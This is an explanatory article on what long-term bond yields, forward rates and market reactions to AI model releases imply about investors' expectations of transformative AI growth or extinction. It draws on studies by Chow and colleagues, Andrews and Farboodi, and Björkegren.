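If investors confidently expected 30% growth for the next ten years, even the lowest estimate implies a rise in real rates that would be hard to miss. For 5% growth, the lowest and average estimates imply rises small enough to support Halperin's doubt that interest rates could reveal a moderate boom.

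The range in the last column is very wide, and the data cannot narrow it. Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which forecasters changed their expected growth by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out noisy data from crises, though they say the results mostly hold up without this step. An increase of 28 points is 56 times as large as the biggest revision they kept. Predicting the level of the rate instead of the change works even worse. The line fitted to ordinary bonds and GDP growth starts from an implausible −2% at zero growth, so extending it to 30% growth gives a real rate of only 3.7%.

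The relationship between growth and real rates may also not be linear for a change as large as transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues warned in their original post. They added that past data provide little evidence about the effect of uncertainty. When forecasters raise expected growth by a few tenths of a point, they usually aren't much less sure of the future, and few workers have reason to fear for their wages. An AI boom could bring much faster growth, more uncertainty and fear about wages all at once. The mechanisms that could lower rates, such as saving out of fear or a rapid increase in new goods, have therefore barely operated in the period the estimates are based on.

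The closest real cases of very fast growth don't help much. China's economy grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, while Chinese savers earned close to nothing on bank deposits after inflation. Households also saved a great deal, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the state capped deposit rates and restricted investment abroad, so the market didn't set those rates. China was also catching up with richer countries that had money to lend, whereas a world growing at 30% would have no richer countries to borrow from.

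These estimates are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect in an AI boom than to its size. A very low real yield is strong evidence against a widely shared belief in 30% growth, because several unusual conditions would have to combine to cancel even a five-point rise in yields. But the estimates can't support converting a yield of, for example, 3% into a precise growth forecast.

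### Fear of war and extinction

Extinction risk can't be tested against history in the same way, because nobody has a reliable record of how likely people thought extinction was. The nearest substitute is the fear of nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how this fear relates to saving. Their post says that people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, while their 2023 paper says that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate in the United States. The post is almost certainly right, because one of the studies they cite, by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

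That study used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Others compared American saving over the Cold War with opinion polls and with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of scientists thinks the world is to catastrophe. A comparison of 19 OECD countries in the 1980s found that countries where people were more afraid of nuclear war tended to save less. This pattern fits the theory, but those countries may also have differed from the rest in many other ways, and none of the studies measured interest rates.

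Nuclear war is also a poor stand-in for extinction, because fear of a disaster that people survive can lower interest rates instead of raising them. During actual wars, rates also reflect lenders' worries about whether governments will repay. In long-run data, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, which Chow and colleagues attribute to default risk.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a closer example of a sudden change in the risk of catastrophe. One study found that shares in American companies fell further if the companies' headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Another, using daily share prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico, concluded that investors saw very little chance of nuclear weapons being used. We can't tell from share prices whether investors judged the risk correctly or ignored an outcome in which selling their shares would have done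 them no good.

Research on ordinary mortality is more solid. Besides the studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite American survey data in which people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social background. The only evidence they describe from a population-wide change comes from Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy went with a 3% increase in years of schooling. These findings can't be used to calculate how far a 1% yearly risk of extinction would move a bond yield, so economists still depend entirely on the formula for that number.

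## What the level of long-term yields implies about AI

Few buyers of 30-year bonds are certain about AI. An investor might see a one in five chance of transformative AI by 2056 and otherwise expect an ordinary economy. The Ramsey rule gives a 31% interest rate for 30% growth, but this assumes investors are certain of that growth. Partial belief raises yields much less, so 31% is the wrong rate to look for in bond prices.

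### From a probability to a yield

Investors price a bond at the average of its discount factors over every future they think possible. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of those futures AI makes the bond worthless before it matures, through extinction or enormous wealth, and that in the others AI makes no difference. The price is then lower by the fraction $p$, and the yield, in log form, is higher by

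$$-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of years to maturity. The formula is only an illustration, because a boom would leave a bond with some value. The last column of the table therefore works through a specific case. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until the end of 2041 and by 30% a year from then on, γ is 1, and a bond bought now matures fifteen years into the boom. By then people are 39 times richer than they would have been, so the repayment is worth 1/39 as much to them.

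| Chance that investors give it | Rise in 10-year yield if the bond becomes worthless | Rise in 30-year yield if the bond becomes worthless | Rise in 30-year yield, 30% growth from the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points | 0.34 points |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 100% | no buyers | no buyers | 12.2 |

The numbers in the upper rows are small because bond prices are averages of discount factors, while people tend to average interest rates. If the log rate is 3% without AI and 27% with it, and the two cases are equally likely, the average rate is 15%. But a promise of one dollar in thirty years is worth 41 cents in the first case and practically nothing in the second. The average is about 20 cents, and a bond at that price yields only 5.3% because almost all of its value comes from the case without AI.

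The dispute about γ also matters much less if investors only partly believe in the boom. If they are sure of the 2041 boom, raising γ from 1 to 2 doubles the rise in the yield, from 12.2 points to 24.5. If they give the boom a 20% chance, the rise goes from 0.72 points to 0.74, because the bond would already lose 97% of its value in a boom with γ at 1, and a higher γ can add little to that loss.

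Real investors would spread their probabilities over many arrival dates. In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues modeled the chance of arrival as 2% a year until 2030, then 3% until 2036, then 4%, based on Cotra's forecast. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would bring extinction instead of 30% growth, and then tried shorter and longer timelines. The formula needs only the chance of arrival within thirty years, and its results are within a percentage point of the full model's in every case.

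| Assumed chance of arrival | Implied chance by 2052 | Rise in 30-year yield, formula | Rise in 30-year yield, their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that investors put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years. But the size of those numbers depends heavily on what happens after the ten years. They assumed that the yearly chance stays the same, so a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 leaves only a one in 64 chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2052. If investors instead saw a 50% chance by 2027 but thought today's methods would otherwise fail to produce it for decades, a 30-year yield would rise by only 2.3 points. The effect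 on a shorter bond would be clearer. If 30% growth began after five years, a 10-year bond would lose about 70% of its value, and a 50% chance of that would add 4.4 points to its yield.

### What forward rates add about timing

Forward rates, which apply to particular future years, separate early dates from late ones. If AI would make a bond worthless on arrival, the forward rate for any year equals the rate without AI plus the chance that AI arrives in that year, given that it hasn't arrived before. A 2% chance adds two points. Three investors could each see a 20% chance of losing everything on a 30-year bond, and so agree on its yield, but disagree completely about when:

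| When the 20% chance falls | 10-year yield | Average forward rate, years 11 to 30 | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first ten years | +2.2 points | no change | +0.7 points |
| Evenly over thirty years | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| All after the first ten years | no change | +1.1 | +0.7 |

The chance of extinction also reaches its full effect on forward rates sooner than the chance of a growth boom. A 2% yearly chance of extinction adds two percentage points to the forward rate for every future year. A 2% yearly chance of a boom with 30% growth adds about 1.4 points to the rate for the fifth year and 1.8 points for the tenth, because money loses most of its value to people only after a few years of such growth.

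On 3 December 2026 the 2-year TIPS yielded 2.81%, the 10-year 2.93% and the 30-year 3.31%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. These yields imply an average forward rate of about 3.0% for years 3 to 10 and 3.5% for years 11 to 30. If AI were the only reason for this half-point difference, investors would see an extra chance of about 0.5% a year from 2037 on, or 10% over the two decades. But the term premium alone could easily explain the difference.

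The nearly flat forward curve doesn't rule out that investors expect transformative AI, since a constant yearly chance of its arrival would raise all forward rates by the same amount. But the flatness makes it unlikely that they expect AI to arrive in the early 2030s or not at all, because that belief would raise forward rates for those years but not for later ones.

### Yields from 2020 to December 2026

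Long-term rates fell to extremely low levels during the pandemic. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the money's purchasing power. Anyone who expected 30% annual growth or extinction had no reason to buy it. But British pension funds buy such bonds to match the pensions they have promised, whatever they think about growth, so this yield is a poorer guide to beliefs than it seems.

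American real yields rose by two percentage points during 2022. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues attributed the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and higher central bank rates, and said yields were roughly back to their pre-pandemic level. Yields have since risen by almost two more points.

| Date | American 30-year real yield | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | −0.4% | Chow and colleagues |
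| End of 2022 | 1.6% | Chow and colleagues |
| End of March 2026 | 2.75% | Mercatus Center |
| Mid-August 2026 | about 3% | Robertson |
| 23 November 2026 | 3.19% | *US-Anleihen* |
| 3 December 2026 | 3.31% | Yicai |

The nominal 10-year yield, which the press follows more closely, was under 4% when the war with Iran began in late February 2026. It passed 5% in mid-September and peaked at 5.36% on 7 October, its highest in regular trading since 2002, according to Bloomberg (2026). A sell-off in technology and AI shares then led investors to buy bonds, which lowered the yield towards 4.8%, before high inflation figures brought it back above 5%. On 4 December, after a report that American employment had fallen slightly, it dropped by 6.8 basis points to 5.008%, according to RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Notably Higher Following Soft Jobs Data* (2026). By the formula, a move of that size in a 30-year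 yield corresponds to a change of about two percentage points in the chance of transformative AI, so the market's reaction to a single jobs report can obscure a fair amount of news about AI.

Most of the 2026 rise was in real yields. In July, Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) reported that lower expected inflation had barely helped borrowers because real rates had risen. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found the same pattern in the 10-year yield between late February and late September. The real yield at the Treasury's auctions of 10-year TIPS rose from 2.438% in July to 2.653% in September and 2.903% in November, the highest since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a report on aktiencheck.de.

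A greater chance that bonds become worthless would have much the same effect, since it cuts the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds by the same fraction. Because this leaves the ratio of the two prices unchanged, Andrews and Farboodi use the ratio to separate such a chance from other influences. The ratio was fairly stable in 2026, but any other cause of higher real rates, such as a larger term premium, would also leave it unchanged, so its stability isn't evidence about AI in particular.

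### What the December yields imply

To get from a yield back to a probability, one needs to know what the bond would yield if investors expected nothing unusual from AI. Call this baseline $b$ and the actual yield $y$, both as ordinary yearly rates. The chance that AI makes the bond worthless before it matures is then

$$p = 1-\left(\frac{1+b}{1+y}\right)^{T}.$$

Nobody can observe $b$, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table applies the formula to the 30-year real yield on three dates, attributing the whole gap between yield and baseline to AI.

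| Baseline without AI | End of 2022 (yield 1.6%) | End of March 2026 (2.75%) | 3 December 2026 (3.31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 16% | 40% | 49% |
| 1.6% | 0% | 29% | 39% |
| 2.0% | below zero | 20% | 32% |
| 2.5% | below zero | 7% | 21% |
| 2.8% | below zero | below zero | 14% |

All of these baselines are defensible. Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8% for an economy without transformative AI, while the actual yield when they wrote was 1.6%. The December yield implies a chance of about one in seven with the first baseline and about two in five with the second. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the neutral rate differ by about a percentage point, enough to move the chance implied by the December yield from about 40% to about 20%. Inflation, government borrowing and tighter monetary policy could also explain much of the rise since 2022, and each of these explanations raises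 the baseline and lowers the implied chance. The 30-year yield is therefore consistent both with investors expecting a substantial chance of transformative AI by 2056 and with their expecting none.

Shorter bonds allow firmer estimates about nearer dates, because an error in the baseline accumulates over fewer years. For the 10-year TIPS at 2.93%, a baseline of 2% implies a 9% chance that AI makes the bond worthless by the end of 2036, a baseline of 1% implies 17%, and a baseline of zero implies 25%. If AI starts a 30% boom at the end of 2031, the bond keeps about 30% of its value, so the same baselines imply somewhat higher chances of 12%, 24% and 36%. Even if a generous share of the yield is attributed to AI, investors as a group seem to think that growth on this scale is unlikely to start by 2031. Strong precautionary saving or another mechanism that lowers rates could weaken this conclusion,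 but it would have to offset several percentage points of yield.

A cruder method skips the baseline and estimates growth from the past relationship between yields and growth. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to real yields and the growth that followed them, but warned that using it to forecast growth meant taking it "far too seriously". At the end of 2022, a 10-year real yield of 1.6% in the United States gave a forecast of 2.6% yearly growth over the next ten years, and a yield of −0.2% in Britain gave 0.7%. For December's yield of 2.93%, the same line gives growth of about 4% a year, similar to the best years of the late 1990s and far below 30%. But when the 10-year TIPS yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen*, the line would have forecast growth of more than 5% a year, and the American economy grew by less than 2% a year over the following decade.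 The record also shows that yields can be a point and a half above today's without anyone believing in transformative AI.

### Stagnation and falling prices

Investors could also believe there is a real chance of transformative AI and still accept a low yield, if they think the economy might otherwise do very badly. If growth stopped altogether, people in 2056 would be no richer than today. With γ at 1, a 30-year bond would then be worth 71% more than with growth of 1.8% a year, because the repayment would go to poorer people who need it more. A 14% chance of stagnation would therefore offset the effect on the bond's price of a 10% chance that AI makes it worthless, and a 28% chance would offset a 20% chance. With γ at 2, the bond would be worth 192% more, and a 10% chance of stagnation would be enough to offset a 20% chance that AI makes it worthless.

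Chow and colleagues tested this in their own model. With Cotra's timelines and a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, the 30-year yield still rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 without stagnation. Stagnation in their model could begin in any year up to 2053, and a late start affects a bond much less than an early one. If growth stopped only in 2041, the bond would gain 31% instead of 71%. The prospect of stagnation could therefore offset the effect of a moderate belief in transformative AI on yields if γ is high and stagnation starts soon. It can't offset the effect of a strong belief, because the probabilities of the two futures can't add up to more than 100%.

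AI might also cause prices to fall. TIPS would then return more than their quoted yield, because the government repays at least the original principal even after deflation. Suppose an investor buys a new 10-year TIPS at 2.93% and prices fall by 2% a year. The principal repaid after ten years would buy 22% more than it did at the start, so the real return would be about 4.7% a year. Investors who expected this would accept a lower quoted yield, which would then understate the real interest rate.

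Ordinary bond yields make it unlikely that the deflation guarantee on TIPS matters much. Investors who expected falling prices would buy nominal 30-year bonds at a yield of 5.42% until the yield was much lower. The gap between that yield and the 30-year TIPS yield was 2.11 points on 3 December, so investors still seem to expect inflation. British inflation-linked bonds have no such guarantee, yet their 10-year yield was lower than the American one at the end of 2022. The guarantee is also worth very little on an old bond. If a bond's principal has already grown by half, prices would have to fall by a third before the guarantee took effect. A small fall would be enough for the bond that the Treasury sold again in November, because its principal had gained less than 1%. Comparing old and new bonds that mature at about the same time would show what investors pay for the guarantee.

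### Long timelines or mispriced bonds

Even a perfect measure of investors' beliefs wouldn't show whether those beliefs are right. Chow and colleagues attributed the low yields of January 2023 to either long timelines or a huge mistake by investors, and they leaned towards long timelines. They cited cases in which share prices reflected facts that the public didn't know. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, traders seem to have worked out which company was responsible before any official finding. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after news of hydrogen bomb tests, though the use of lithium was secret.

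Bond traders would have had a strong reason to look into AI. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, whose price would fall by about 4% for each point that yields rose. The three-point rise implied by Cotra's forecast would have cost them about $2 trillion. Chow and colleagues counted only bonds with more than ten years left and estimated a loss of about $1 trillion. An investor can bet on such a fall by short selling, which means selling borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. If yields rose by three points, a fund that holds long-dated TIPS would lose about 60% of its value, and a short seller of the fund would gain about as much.

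Three years and eleven months later, that bet looks good. The 30-year real yield has risen by 1.7 percentage points, more than half of the three-point gap that Chow and colleagues found. That means a gain of about a third on the same fund before interest and other costs. But the seller would have made this money even if nobody had changed their mind about AI, since inflation and government deficits also pushed yields up. Chow and colleagues point to a more general version of this problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Any test of whether prices are correct also tests the model used to calculate the correct price. If the baseline is uncertain by a point, a believer in short timelines and a sceptic can both treat the same yield as evidence for their view.

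Halperin still favoured long timelines in a Mercatus Center interview at the end of March 2026. The real yield of 2.75% was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but it was within the historical range and did not reflect the growth that people in San Francisco were betting on when they invested tens of billions of dollars in AI. Halperin thought investors did not expect 30% growth within five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty. Halperin thought a rapid acceleration was quite possible in the longer run, if AI came close to automating all human work, but that the nearer future might look more like the internet boom of the late 1990s.

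The 30-year real yield has risen another 0.56 points since then. If AI were the entire reason, investors who in March put the chance of no transformative AI within thirty years at 90% would now put it at 76%, a large change in eight months. Halperin's view of the next ten years would still mostly hold, because the 10-year yield leaves little room for an early boom.

### Why few people may bet on AI through bonds

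Critics of the efficient-market argument can accept that professional investors are competent, because the bet is risky even for someone who is right. The 10-year yield fell by about half a percentage point after its October peak. A similar fall in long real yields would have raised the price of the fund in the example by about 10%, and a short seller with a position three times their stake would have lost about a third of that stake. AI shares fell over the same period, so investors who expected transformative AI and had also bought those shares lost on both bets. Traders forced to close their positions then would not profit even if they turned out to be right in 2041.

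A bet on extinction may also never pay off, since yields would have no time to rise if AI went from harmless to lethal overnight. Chow and colleagues reply that this requires a very sudden catastrophe that the market fails to foresee until the last day. That is a reasonable answer for most scenarios, but traders who expect growth still have a better reason to bet than those who expect extinction. Bond prices would collapse at the start of a boom, when the winners are not yet much richer and can still enjoy the money. A bet on extinction pays off in time only if other investors become frightened well before the end. Yields should therefore be a better guide to expectations of growth than to fears of extinction.

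Disagreement among investors is a further problem, because bond prices reflect beliefs roughly in proportion to the wealth of the people who hold them. Suppose that people who own 5% of all wealth see a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2056 and everyone else sees no chance. With γ at 1, the price of a 30-year bond is what it would be if everyone saw a 2.5% chance, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to its yield. If the believers owned 20% of wealth, the effect would be about a third of a point, which is less than the yield moved between the end of March and early December 2026.

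Market prices normally reflect the views of well-informed people, because they bet more heavily and others learn from the prices they set. But people who understand AI have little reason to bet on it in the Treasury market. If they expect a boom, shares in AI companies or private stakes in AI laboratories offer much larger profits, and many of them already hold such shares through their jobs. The investors who set long bond yields are mostly pension funds, insurers, banks and central banks, which have other reasons to hold the bonds and seldom need a view on AI in 2045. Low yields in 2023 are therefore good evidence that the investors who control most of the world's money were not expecting transformative AI soon, but weaker evidence that the few people with a detailed view of AI were wrong.

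## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Nobody knows what a 30-year bond would yield if investors expected nothing unusual from AI, so the level of yields is consistent with very different beliefs about AI. Changes over a few weeks are easier to interpret. The budget outlook, the neutral rate and people's impatience usually change little in that time, so an unusual move in yields around a piece of AI news may show how the news changed investors' expectations. Economists call this kind of test an event study and have long used it to measure how share prices respond to mergers and profit reports.

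The researcher lists the dates on which news arrived, measures how far prices moved in a window around each date, and compares the average move with moves around ordinary dates. Each window also contains unrelated news, such as an inflation report. If that other news falls at random, its effects largely cancel out over many windows.

An event study detects only surprises. If a new model is exactly as good as investors expected, yields shouldn't move, even if investors think AI is very important. The moves are also small. If AI might make a 30-year bond worthless before it matures, a ten-basis-point fall in the bond's yield corresponds to a drop of about three percentage points in the chance of that happening.

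Economists often measure how prices react to a macroeconomic announcement within a window of 30 to 60 minutes. Ozdagli's *Not So Fast* describes the usual reasoning that prices react very quickly and a wider window lets in other news that can bias the result. News about a new AI model doesn't arrive at a single moment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its public release. Investors can also be slow to understand a model's implications. Björkegren notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) that commentators attributed the plunge in Nvidia's share price on 27 January 2025 to a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

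Studies of AI releases therefore use windows of weeks, which makes their results noisy. If the 10-year yield typically moves by six basis points a day, it typically moves by about 33 over thirty trading days. The average change over thirty separate windows would still typically differ from zero by about six basis points through chance alone, so an effect of ten basis points would barely stand out.

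### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi have revised their study several times since July 2025. The July 2026 version covers the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in November 2022, to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They picked these companies because each had a top-ten model in more than 60% of the rankings they collected from the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The sample has 31 releases on 30 dates, since GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day. They chose releases over events such as profit reports because new models show how fast the technology is improving and have less to do with company finances.

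They measure changes in yields on Treasuries of one to thirty years and TIPS of two to twenty years, using curves that the Federal Reserve fits to market prices. Their windows cover either 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

Windows this wide overlap, especially in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 release dates. Every trading day of that year lies within 30 trading days of some release, and all but about nine lie within 15. For example, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, one trading day before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, three after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 17 before GPT-5.2. A simple average would count that day's change in yields four times, as though each release had caused all of it.

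Andrews and Farboodi use a regression, following Björkegren, to divide each day's change among the releases around it:

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{s}\alpha_j\,1\{t=\tau+j\}+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in a yield on day $t$, and τ (tau) runs over the release dates. The term $1\{t=\tau+j\}$ equals one if day $t$ comes $j$ trading days after release τ and zero otherwise, so $\alpha_j$ is the typical change in the yield $j$ trading days after a release, with negative $j$ meaning days before it. The window starts $b$ days before the release and ends $s$ days after it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything else that moved the yield. For 17 November, the modeled change is $\alpha_0+\alpha_{-1}+\alpha_3+\alpha_{-17}$ plus $\varepsilon_t$. The total effect of a release is the sum of the $\alpha_j$ over the window.

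This correction for overlap works fully only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. If GPT-5 mattered far more to investors than GPT-4.1, the estimates mix their effects. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this and argue that an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Two ways to rule out chance

With so few dates, the usual statistical formulas are unreliable, so Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test. They draw 5,000 sets of random trading days, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and run the regression on each set. The p-value is the share of these sets that produce a total at least as extreme as the real one, so a p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of them do. The test assumes that companies' release dates within a year are as good as random.

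Companies may not choose dates that way. One may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test therefore keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases matter, the true alignment should produce a more extreme result than nearly all the shifted ones. The test requires no assumption about how companies pick dates, but it does require yields to behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi drop eight dates after early July 2025.

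Testing many bonds makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. Andrews and Farboodi report results for twelve combinations of bond type and maturity, so they also calculate a single corrected p-value for all twelve together.

### Falling yields, mostly on good news

In simple averages, yields at some maturities fell by more than ten basis points around releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the regression, yields move normally until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then start to fall. Both Treasury and TIPS yields fall, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop. For the 10-year Treasury and the 15-day window, the p-value is below 0.005 in the permutation test and 0.04 in the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, the p-values rise to 0.04 and 0.19.

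Andrews and Farboodi then check whether each release was good news about the pace of AI progress. They use Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have forecast when someone will first announce a general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as good news if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after it. That happened around 17 releases, and the forecast moved to a later date around the other 13.

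The table gives the corrected p-values.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence in the top row is weaker than it looks, because testing two windows gives two chances to get a low p-value by luck. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to correct for this. For all 30 releases, that gives 0.078 in the permutation test and 0.16 in the time-shift test, and neither meets the usual 5% standard. For the 17 good-news releases, it gives 0.014 and 0.06.

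The split by forecasts is the best evidence in the study that AI has something to do with the fall in yields. If releases merely tended to coincide with other news that lowered yields, that would not obviously explain why the pattern lines up with forecasts about AI. Andrews and Farboodi also rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For the 10-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean identical orders) is 0.61 over 15 days, with a p-value below 0.005, but only 0.22 over 30 days, which could easily be chance.

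If good news lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but yields hardly moved around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't disappointing. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. But that probability has stayed above 95% since late 2023, so the averages come almost entirely from the releases of 2022 and 2023. They can't explain why yields hardly moved around the 11 slower releases of 2024 and 2025.

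### Inflation, shares and default insurance

Andrews and Farboodi find that Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to TIPS around AI model releases, though the result is only marginally significant. If releases had changed only the chance that bonds become worthless, the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices wouldn't have moved. Something else must therefore have moved Treasuries too, most likely lower expected long-run inflation. A change in the chance of extreme outcomes could still explain part of the fall in TIPS yields.

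Around model releases, the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Nvidia's shares both moved much as they do around random dates, except for short stretches early in the window. This counts somewhat against the idea that releases brought important news about AI, since most of the companies in the sample depend on Nvidia's chips. However, the test is not very sensitive. A share that typically moves 3% a day moves about 16% over thirty trading days, so even an average over thirty separate windows could miss an effect of 5%.

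Andrews and Farboodi also test Kung, Lustig and Paron's explanation that good AI news makes US government debt safer. The price of five-year credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a US default, showed little unusual movement around releases, except early in the window around the faster ones. The safer-debt argument is mainly about budget surpluses over thirty years, so five-year swap prices might not reflect it. But five-year Treasury yields also fell, and safer debt in later decades wouldn't explain that.

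Corporate bonds give a similar result. If good AI news made only government debt safer, Treasury yields would fall more than corporate yields, widening the gap between them. The gap widened around the slower releases but not the faster ones. Andrews and Farboodi warn against reading too much into this, because AI news also affects the risk of lending to companies that are heavily exposed to AI. Even so, neither test supports the safer-debt explanation.

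### What the fall would mean for expected growth

Andrews and Farboodi infer a change in beliefs from the fall in yields by assuming that one typical household sets bond prices. In their model, lower expected growth reduces the forward rate for every future year by the same amount, while greater uncertainty about long-run growth reduces the rates for distant years most. They can therefore distinguish the two by comparing how much near and distant forward rates fell.

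They compare TIPS forward rates for years beyond the tenth around releases with those around all other dates. The rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around releases. Randomly chosen dates produced a difference that large in only about 1% of draws. The fall was about the same for all the years they examined, so they conclude that uncertainty played little role. They acknowledge in their September 2025 version that the method can't detect small changes in uncertainty, so this conclusion is less well supported than the one about the average fall.

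If the whole 0.098 points reflects expected growth, and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. If it all reflects extreme outcomes, the average release lowered their yearly probability by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total reduction would be 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extreme outcomes.

Andrews and Farboodi themselves find these totals suspiciously large. Chow and colleagues assumed growth of 1.8% a year without transformative AI, so a fall of 1.47 points would leave almost no growth. The other total is also hard to believe, because the yearly probability could fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least that high in late 2022. That would mean a chance of about 45% over years 11 to 30. That belief alone would have added about two points to the 30-year real yield, yet the actual yield was only 1.6%.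 Multiplying by 30 also exaggerates the total, because the windows overlap.

Andrews and Farboodi blame the model, which assumes that everyone can insure against every risk, that growth follows a convenient statistical pattern, and that the size of the AI boom is unrelated to when extreme outcomes arrive. They call these assumptions implausible and now present the result as one of several possible interpretations.

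### How the interpretation changed

The main finding has held up through every version, but its meaning has not.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 | 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 | 30 dates, November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | Five, including DeepSeek | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Method | Average change | Median change | Regression for overlapping windows |
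| Implied fall in expected growth per release, if γ is 2 | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |

In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that investors took AI seriously but that new models "may have fueled pessimism". In the September version, they dropped that phrase from the summary and added evidence that forecasters had been pleasantly surprised by some of the progress. Marginal Revolution still answered the question in the paper's new title with "No" and reprinted the abstract. A month later, in the newspaper article *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth.

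By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi no longer claimed to know which way investors' growth expectations had moved. Other economists had responded to their earlier drafts with models in which good AI news lowers yields because workers save out of fear, rich people save more, or government debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi now write that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The evidence that yields fell mostly on good news also made disappointment with AI's progress a much less likely cause of the fall.

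The new interpretation is more cautious but harder to test. Under the simple theory, a fall in yields meant lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, and a rise meant the reverse. If good news can push yields either way, their direction no longer shows whether investors are hopeful. The remaining claim is that AI news moved the price of government debt at all, and its strength depends on how reliable the event study is.

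### Open and closed models

Björkegren noticed that nearly all the models in the 2025 versions were closed, meaning that only the developer can run or change them. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Björkegren's sample adds open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. The table shows the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

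| 30-year bond | After closed releases | After open releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | down 13 to 18 basis points | up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. The falls in yields around closed models and the rises around open ones would roughly cancel out, so the totals would no longer be puzzlingly large. The gap between closed and open models is smaller for TIPS, which suggests that nearly half the difference comes from expected inflation.

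Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, and Chinese companies are more likely to release them, but the results don't depend consistently on a model's ranking, its distance from the best model of the time or, among open models, whether it is Chinese. Björkegren also finds little difference between releases after which Metaculus forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later. This conflicts with the central result of the July 2026 study. The two samples differ a good deal. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around the faster releases, though the result is less significant.

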